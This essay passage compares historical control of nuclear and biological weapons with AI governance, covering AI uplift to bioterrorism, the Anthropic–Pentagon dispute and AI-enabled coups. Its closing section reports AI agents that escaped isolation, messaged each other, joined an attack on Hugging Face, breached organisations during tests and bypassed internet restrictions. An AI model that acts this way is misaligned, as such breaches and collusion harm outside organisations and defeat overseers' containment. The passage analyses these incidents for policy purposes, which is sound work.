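A biological attack could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb under the right conditions, but Koblentz argues that biological weapons make a poor deterrent. A threat of retaliation works only if the enemy believes that the victim could still do terrible damage after a surprise attack. A nuclear explosion has fairly predictable effects, but those of a biological weapon depend on the weather, and a retaliating country may not be able to wait for the right conditions. The enemy may also have vaccines, drugs or masks.

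A government that wants to deter anyone must reveal something about its weapons. But biological weapons work best as a surprise, and revealing details would help the enemy prepare. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept a secret reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads. Its commanders had permission to fire them if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. Israel and the United States learned of this only in 1995, so the reserve could not have deterred them.

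Koblentz was answering Susan Martin, who had argued that biological weapons would let small states deter great powers, much as nuclear weapons do. His Iraqi example is strong evidence against her argument, though a government could avoid Iraq's mistake by announcing its threat.

Threatening to retaliate against a biological attack is also difficult, because the victim may not know who did it. Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread germs or toxins about a dozen times before anyone outside the sect realised. American investigators took years to reach a conclusion about the anthrax letters, and a government deciding how to respond in a crisis could not wait that long. A third party might also attack one country and frame another, starting a war between them.

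A government may strike first if it fears an attack that it cannot deter. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a medicine factory in Sudan because officials believed it was linked to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda. Some members of the administration had doubted the intelligence.

#### Why inspectors struggle

Laboratories use much the same equipment to make vaccines, study defences and develop biological weapons. A government also doesn't need a large stockpile, because it can grow more germs when it wants them. Inspectors may therefore find nothing that could only be used for weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of checks for the Biological Weapons Convention. It said the checks would be too weak to catch cheats but intrusive enough to expose commercial and military secrets.

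Supporters of inspections reply that even a small chance of discovery would deter most governments, because biological weapons have little military value. Koblentz doubts that their military value is so low. For example, a dissatisfied state might use them to disable ports and airfields without destroying them. He cites a US government count of countries suspected of developing these weapons, which rose from four in 1972 to thirteen by 2002. Some of those suspicions may have been wrong, and Carus's later count of active programmes was lower. But both counts suggest that the ban did not stop governments from starting new programmes.

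Secrecy can also keep a government's own leaders from controlling its weapons. In May 1990 President Gorbachev secretly ordered Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons organisation, to stop its offensive work. Its head, General Yury Kalinin, helped draft the order and inserted a loophole that let its funding continue. He then withheld the order from the directors of the institutes. On a much smaller scale, CIA scientists kept some toxins after President Nixon ordered all such stocks destroyed, and Congress found out in 1975.

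Legally allowing only some states to have biological weapons would therefore have few of the advantages of the same arrangement for nuclear weapons. Those states could not easily count each other's weapons, threaten each other credibly or be sure who had attacked them. A general ban is probably still better, even if it is poorly enforced, because it forces governments to hide the work and keep it smaller than it might otherwise be.

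### Frequent small attacks and one very large one

A monopoly can prevent many private attacks while leaving the risk of a huge war. Some invented figures for one century show why counting attacks is misleading:

| | Private attacks (5,000 deaths each) | Deaths in private attacks | Chance of a nuclear war (500 million deaths) | Expected deaths in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private actors and states may hold the weapon | 50 | 250,000 | 10% | 50 million |
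| Only states may hold it | 1 | 5,000 | 10% | 50 million |
| Nobody may hold it, and most states comply | 5 | 25,000 | 2% | 10 million |

The state monopoly prevents 49 of the 50 private attacks and saves 245,000 lives, but reduces total expected deaths by only about 0.5%. The general ban allows five times as many private attacks as the monopoly, perhaps because some old weapons go missing while states dismantle them, but its expected death toll is about a fifth of the monopoly's.

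If the monopoly raised the chance of nuclear war from 10% to just 10.05%, that would cancel the benefit of preventing the private attacks. Nobody can estimate that chance nearly so precisely. Experience would not settle the question either, because nine out of ten centuries under the monopoly would have one private attack and no nuclear war.

The table is based on the assumption that private attacks don't affect the chance of war, which may be wrong. If each attack had a one in a thousand chance of starting a nuclear war between states, that would add 500,000 expected deaths per attack, a hundred times the number killed by the attack itself. The best reason for keeping nuclear weapons from private actors may therefore be that an attack by one of them could start a war between governments.

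The balance also changes if a private attack could be as deadly as a war. A single attack with a contagious disease that killed 50 million people would match the expected toll of nuclear war in the table, so a rule that prevented only that attack would still be very valuable.

### What would have happened without the monopoly?

If governments had let private actors own nuclear weapons after 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union would almost certainly have built their arsenals anyway, because they feared each other. Few companies would have had any use for a bomb. The laws against private possession therefore did not cause the arms race, and they kept few companies out of it.

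State control of bomb material probably mattered more. If companies had been free to sell highly enriched uranium to anyone, a rich group such as Aum could have skipped the hardest part of making a bomb. Strict licensing might have prevented such sales even if governments had no weapons of their own, as it does in the many countries that have nuclear power but no bombs.

Gromyko's proposed ban might have prevented large nuclear arsenals but left governments in constant fear of hidden bombs. Ten secret warheads could decide a war in a disarmed world, though they hardly matter against a rival with thousands, so governments would have had a strong reason to cheat and to suspect others of cheating. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, which suggests that a nuclear ban might have been broken in the same way.

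The international authority would have reduced this problem by taking over the mines and plants. But it would have needed a way to stop a powerful country from seizing the ones on its territory. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed spreading the plants among several countries, so that a seizure would warn the others and leave them with plants of their own. That would have given them time to prepare, but they might then have restarted the arms race the plan was meant to avoid.

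Defenders of nuclear deterrence instead compare the period since 1945 with the great-power wars that came before. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people, nearly all of them without nuclear weapons. If fear of the bomb prevented another war on that scale between the United States and the Soviet Union, the arsenals may have saved more lives than they have taken so far. Other things also made such a war less likely, including the exhaustion of both countries after 1945 and the division of Europe into two fairly stable blocs. Historians cannot test which factor mattered most, because they have no Cold War without nuclear weapons for comparison.

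## Does the record still apply when biotechnology gets cheaper and private companies lead in AI?

The historical record is a poor guide to AI, because the companies that build the most capable systems have the money, skill, legal freedom and commercial reason to build them. No private developer of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons ever had all four. Some work in biology has become much cheaper, but there is little direct evidence so far that unskilled people can do it, even with help from AI.

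### Horsepox

In January 2018 David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta in Canada, and his colleagues reported that they had recreated horsepox, a virus that scientists believed to be extinct. They worked from its genetic sequence, without a sample of the virus. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company that hoped to turn horsepox into a new smallpox vaccine, provided modest funding, according to Koblentz's *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (2018). The work cost about $100,000, according to *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*.

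People were alarmed because horsepox is closely related to smallpox. Since smallpox was eradicated, only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, have officially held the virus, and governments have relied on guarding those stocks. Scientists had thought that viruses in this family were too large and complicated to build. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that Evans's work showed that they could be built, that the same approach would probably work for smallpox, and that many molecular biologists could follow it.

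Even "many molecular biologists" are a small part of the population. Evans had studied this family of viruses for decades, and the $100,000 did not cover his experience or his laboratory. A virus in a laboratory is not a weapon, either. But governments can no longer keep smallpox out of private hands just by guarding the samples, as they still largely can with plutonium. The American government and the companies that make DNA to order responded by considering how to strengthen checks on orders.

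Koblentz thought the vaccine project had a weak scientific basis and an even weaker business case. If he was right, the public took on a lasting risk for very little benefit. Tonix had no interest in weapons and funded the work in the hope of a product. ICI, whose insecticide led to the nerve agent VX, at least did not know in advance what it would find.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond to a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it.

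In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that mirror bacteria might cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. Nobody could make such bacteria yet, and the group thought it would take at least another decade. They recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the work. Adamala and some of her co-authors had been working towards mirror cells themselves, and they stopped.

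In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the warning, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. Since then the main disagreement has been about how far research toward mirror cells should go. Single mirror molecules may make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued against restricting research on molecules that are very far from a living cell. Nobody is publicly known to have resumed work on a whole mirror bacterium.

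Leo Szilard had much less success in 1939, when he asked physicists to keep their fission results secret. They would have had to give up credit for work they had already done, and they feared that Germany was working on the same thing. The mirror-life scientists gave up something that did not exist, that no rival was known to be close to making, and that no company was selling. Private restraint is most likely to work under those conditions. It can also protect against people who want to do harm, because an attacker would struggle to make a mirror bacterium before well-funded laboratories had shown how.

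### How much could AI help a lone attacker?

AI companies test whether their systems could help someone make a biological weapon, but the test scores don't measure how much more likely an attack becomes. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate that increase for one risk, that of an individual or very small group making a virus and starting an epidemic.

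He imagined a future AI system that would enable an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject to make a virus as complex as influenza, as measured by a randomised trial. The system would also help to produce attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory. His main assumptions about people were as follows.

| Group | Number | Able to make a virus, now | Able, with the AI | Would try each year, per million able people |
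|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03, rising to 0.06 with the AI |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01, rising to 0.02 with the AI |

He then allowed for attackers that police or other defences would stop, and assumed that about a fifth of attacks would grow into an epidemic. His central estimate was that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The ranges in brackets below cover 90% of the probability.

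| Estimate | Without the AI | With the AI and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti: yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Righetti: expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers: yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Reviewers: expected deaths a year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

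Righetti thought expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year if AI also helped attackers find new viruses. His figures with AI describe what might happen without further safeguards, so they are not a forecast.

In his model, the AI makes eleven times as many people capable of the attack, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers much less likely than trained biologists to try.

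The range for today's risk is so wide that its upper end, 1.4%, is higher than the central estimate with AI. Someone pessimistic about the present could therefore expect more danger without AI than Righetti expects with it. The historical record can't narrow the range much, because the absence of large private attacks since 1946 rules out only rates of 3.75% a year or higher, and both of his central estimates are well below that.

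The most doubtful input to Righetti's risk estimates is how many people would try. His figure for biologists amounts to about one attempt a year for every three million who are able, and nobody has data that could confirm a rate that low. If the true figures were a tenth of his, all his estimates would fall by about nine-tenths. Snyder-Beattie's division of the risk depends on a guess that many people would want such weapons if they could get them, and Righetti's estimates depend on a more modest version of that guess.

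#### A trial with novices

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports a trial of the kind that Righetti's threshold calls for. They randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, one with access to AI models from mid-2025 and the other with only the internet, and gave them laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus.

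Of those with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those without it. That difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. But the results make a true improvement of more than about seven percentage points unlikely, and Righetti's scenario requires ten, so the models of mid-2025 had probably not reached his threshold. This supports Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that written advice is a weak substitute for practical experience.

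Righetti assumed that only 1% of science graduates could make a virus today, but more than 6% of the novices in the trial completed the core tasks with only the internet for guidance. His starting figure may therefore be too low, although the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the organisers provided a working laboratory and the tasks were only a model of the real work.

The models in the trial are also out of date. By early October 2026 nobody had published a comparable trial with models released that year, some of which are far more capable. The trial is good evidence that the alarm about novices was premature in 2025, but it cannot show how much help a novice would get now.

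### Help for states and organised groups

AI may be more useful to people who already have laboratories and trained staff than to people without them. In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The first finding is more credible than the second, because Anthropic has commercial reasons to understate the dangers of its product.

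Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson had already objected that AI safety work concentrates on the lone attacker with a virus. Their 2026 paper, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, describes how Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a meeting at the White House complex in 2023. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if someone put them together properly, and he said that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The demonstration made a strong impression on officials, but it didn't show how hard the assembly would be, and most private groups would probably fail at that step.

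Hersman and Nelson think states and terrorist groups get too little attention partly because nobody has all the necessary information. Governments have secret intelligence about who is trying to build weapons. Companies know what their models can do and can see when a user behaves suspiciously, but they lack the classified data needed to design good tests for chemical weapons. Some companies publish test results for pandemic viruses but nothing comparable for chemicals or explosives. Hersman and Nelson want governments and companies to form partnerships in which people with security clearances can work with both kinds of information.

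The historical record supports them, and so does the risk chain model if an attack takes many steps. They object to what companies focus on, which does not contradict Righetti, who says other threats need separate analysis.

AI might also remedy a weakness of organised groups. Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons partly because nobody competent checked Seiichi Endo's work, and secrecy kept the sect from asking outsiders. A similar group could now ask an AI model. The company running the model might notice and tell the police, but the group would not face that risk if it ran a model on its own computers. Asking would also do little good if the leaders still promoted people for loyalty and ignored unwelcome answers.

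### Why companies build AI when they never built bombs

AI might help people make weapons of mass destruction, though it is not one in the sense used here. Some researchers also think a sufficiently capable system could cause a global catastrophe without anyone intending it. For that reason, Brian Tomasik compared AI with nuclear weapons in 2013 and expected governments to take control of it.

In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, he argued that the armed forces of powerful countries would not let private companies develop AI indefinitely. He thought the US military would eventually confiscate the work from Google or Facebook, if it was not already secretly ahead of them. He cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the government network that preceded the internet, as evidence of what the American government could do when it tried hard. He also quoted Sam Altman,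 now the head of OpenAI, who had written that governments would probably outspend any private company once they became serious.

Tomasik listed three ways private developers might escape government control. AI might improve so suddenly that nobody foresaw it, the developers might stay hidden, or they might move to a country where no government could seize their work. None of these has happened. The leading companies work openly in the United States, and the government knows what they are doing. In China, too, companies such as DeepSeek have built the best-known systems, although the state supervises them more closely.

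His forecast has been wrong so far, although he allowed that governments might only "partner closely with Google", which is closer to what has happened. He overlooked the possibility that a government would see the danger and still prefer to be a customer, though it could still take over later.

AI has almost none of the barriers that kept companies out of nuclear weapons. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each invest more in a year than the Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for inflation, and much of that investment goes into data centres. Most experienced AI researchers work for companies. Building a powerful AI model is legal in most countries, including the United States, where it has been a crime since 1946 for a private party to build a nuclear bomb.

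The biggest difference is in the incentives. A company with an atomic bomb could lawfully have sold it only to a government, and DuPont had no possible customer for its plutonium except the government. An AI company can sell the same system to millions of customers. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the company said the blacklisting had cost it billions of dollars in business. By Anthropic's account, then, the Pentagon agreement was a small part of the business at stake.

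A skill that customers pay for can also be dangerous, because an attacker could use an AI model that finds software flaws to break into systems instead of repairing them. Some of the organisations that tried Anthropic's Mythos models for cyber security reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Booz Allen, a large government contractor, said that one analyst had used a Mythos model to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. These are the users' own figures, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed.

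When the pesticide amiton turned out to be a nerve agent, the chemical company ICI stopped selling it and carried on with its other products. An AI company would have much more trouble removing the danger from its product, because a model that is good at biology or programming in general is likely to be good at the harmful parts too. Safeguards can block many harmful requests, but the model still has the ability to carry them out.

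### Who should control AI?

Some writers think governments should do what Tomasik expected. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would start its own project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that start-ups couldn't be trusted with systems far more intelligent than people and couldn't protect those systems from Chinese spies. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. A government can screen staff, guard buildings and punish leaks in ways that companies can't, and voters can remove its leaders.

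The usual objection to government control of AI is that it would concentrate too much power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials who would obey, but a leader who controlled capable enough AI systems might not. Secrecy is also a concern, since governments hid serious accidents in their nuclear and biological programmes for decades.

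Most companies prefer to keep developing AI themselves under public rules. OpenAI supports federal testing of advanced models, and in October 2026 it told California's governor that it favoured mandatory shutdown controls and yearly independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The following month California's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices, and OpenAI called the suit unfair. The dispute suggests that a company and a regulator can disagree widely about what counts as adequate testing.

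Nuclear power is a partial precedent. Since 1954 American companies have been able to own reactors under licence, while the government keeps control of nuclear weapons. This division works because inspectors can count nuclear fuel and measure how enriched it is. There is no similar way to measure when a useful AI model becomes dangerous, so inspectors have to rely on tests that even the developers find hard to interpret.

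Others want an international monopoly, an idea that goes back to the 1946 Baruch Plan for atomic energy. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed that a single institution develop the most advanced AI for its member states, and that those states forbid anyone else to do so. This would remove the race between companies and much of the race between countries. The member states would need a way to detect secret projects. Tracking advanced AI chips might work, as tracking uranium was supposed to in 1946, because very few factories can make the chips. But a finished model is a computer file, which a thief can copy without removing the original.

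Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivalry to continue and try to make it safer. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They argue that if one country seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and sabotage the project. The sabotage might start with hacking and go as far as bombing data centres. They argue that knowing this would deter every power from trying to dominate the others. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because it would invite such an attack.

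Their scheme does not require governments to trust each other, and it applies whether a company or a state runs the data centre. But it is not much like nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment for an attack everybody can see. Under the scheme, a government would have to judge from outside how close a rival's software was to becoming dangerous, and a mistake could start a war. Bombing a data centre would also not destroy the researchers' knowledge or any copies of the model stored elsewhere. An attacker that expected only one good opportunity would have a reason to strike early.

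### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fell out because the company wanted tighter limits on military use of its AI than the government did. People who favour state control tend to assume the opposite, that governments will restrain reckless companies.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the following undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for defence work were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept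 those two.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits or declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors not to do any business with the company.

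#### What each side said

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepted that the government makes military decisions. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) He gave different reasons for the two limits. AI could assemble scattered personal records into a complete picture of anyone's life, and he thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up. He said fully autonomous weapons might prove necessary one day, but today's AI was not reliable enough for them. He said Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

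Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. Thayer (2026) makes a more careful case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He thinks a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but the armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system.

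The court records help with the factual disagreements.

| Question | Pentagon | Anthropic | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could Anthropic switch Claude off during an operation? | It might | It has no access once Claude is installed | The government could not rebut this in California |
| Did it want to approve operations? | Yes, because officials would have had to call it for exceptions | No | The records show an offer of exceptions to the two limits, and no wider demand |
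| Could it train limits into a model? | Yes, so Claude might fail when needed | The military tests each model before using it | Claude had refused some government requests |

#### What the courts decided

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

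In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law, by two votes to one. The majority held that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It reasoned that the company could build its restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that Claude would fail at a critical moment. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that was open about its safety limits (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

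The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the wider ban on federal use remains blocked. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

#### Who was the restraining party?

Anthropic was stricter than the Pentagon on the two disputed uses. The Pentagon did not say it planned either one, only that the law should be the sole limit. Anthropic's refusal therefore mattered only for uses that were harmful but legal, and Amodei's example of the government buying personal records without a warrant suggests that such uses exist.

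Anthropic's restraint was narrow, however. It was willing to help with intelligence and cyber attacks, and it offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable. It also had little power to prevent either of the uses it refused, because a government can turn to a company's competitors unless they refuse too. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September officials were preparing to move all classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks.

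To some extent they did. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI's defence contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If those limits are as strict as they sound, the government accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished another company for demanding. The exact wording could matter a lot, though, especially if OpenAI's limits only repeat what the law already requires.

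DuPont had no such influence in 1945, because the government owned the plutonium, whereas Anthropic owns Claude and only licenses it. The government came closest to the takeover Tomasik predicted when Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but it expelled the company instead. A court might decide differently in a war, when judges tend to defer to the government.

### The companies' own security failures

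A company can take a stand on military use, as Anthropic did, and still lose control of its own systems. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on cyber security. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

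Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July it said that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company paused much of its work on its most capable models (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It also shelved a model planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

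OpenAI and Anthropic were much more open than the governments that ran weapons programmes. They disclosed their failures within weeks or months, while the Soviet Union lied about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk for 13 years. This was partly because the victims were outside companies that could have made the attacks public themselves. If a military laboratory's agents had attacked another secret government system, the public might not have heard about it for decades.

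Being open about the failures did not prevent more of them. OpenAI's September incident came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when the company had strong reason to be careful. It paused, losing time and probably revenue, but only after its containment had failed more than once. Nobody is known to have died in these incidents, but a similar failure might be much harder to contain if the system could also direct laboratory equipment.
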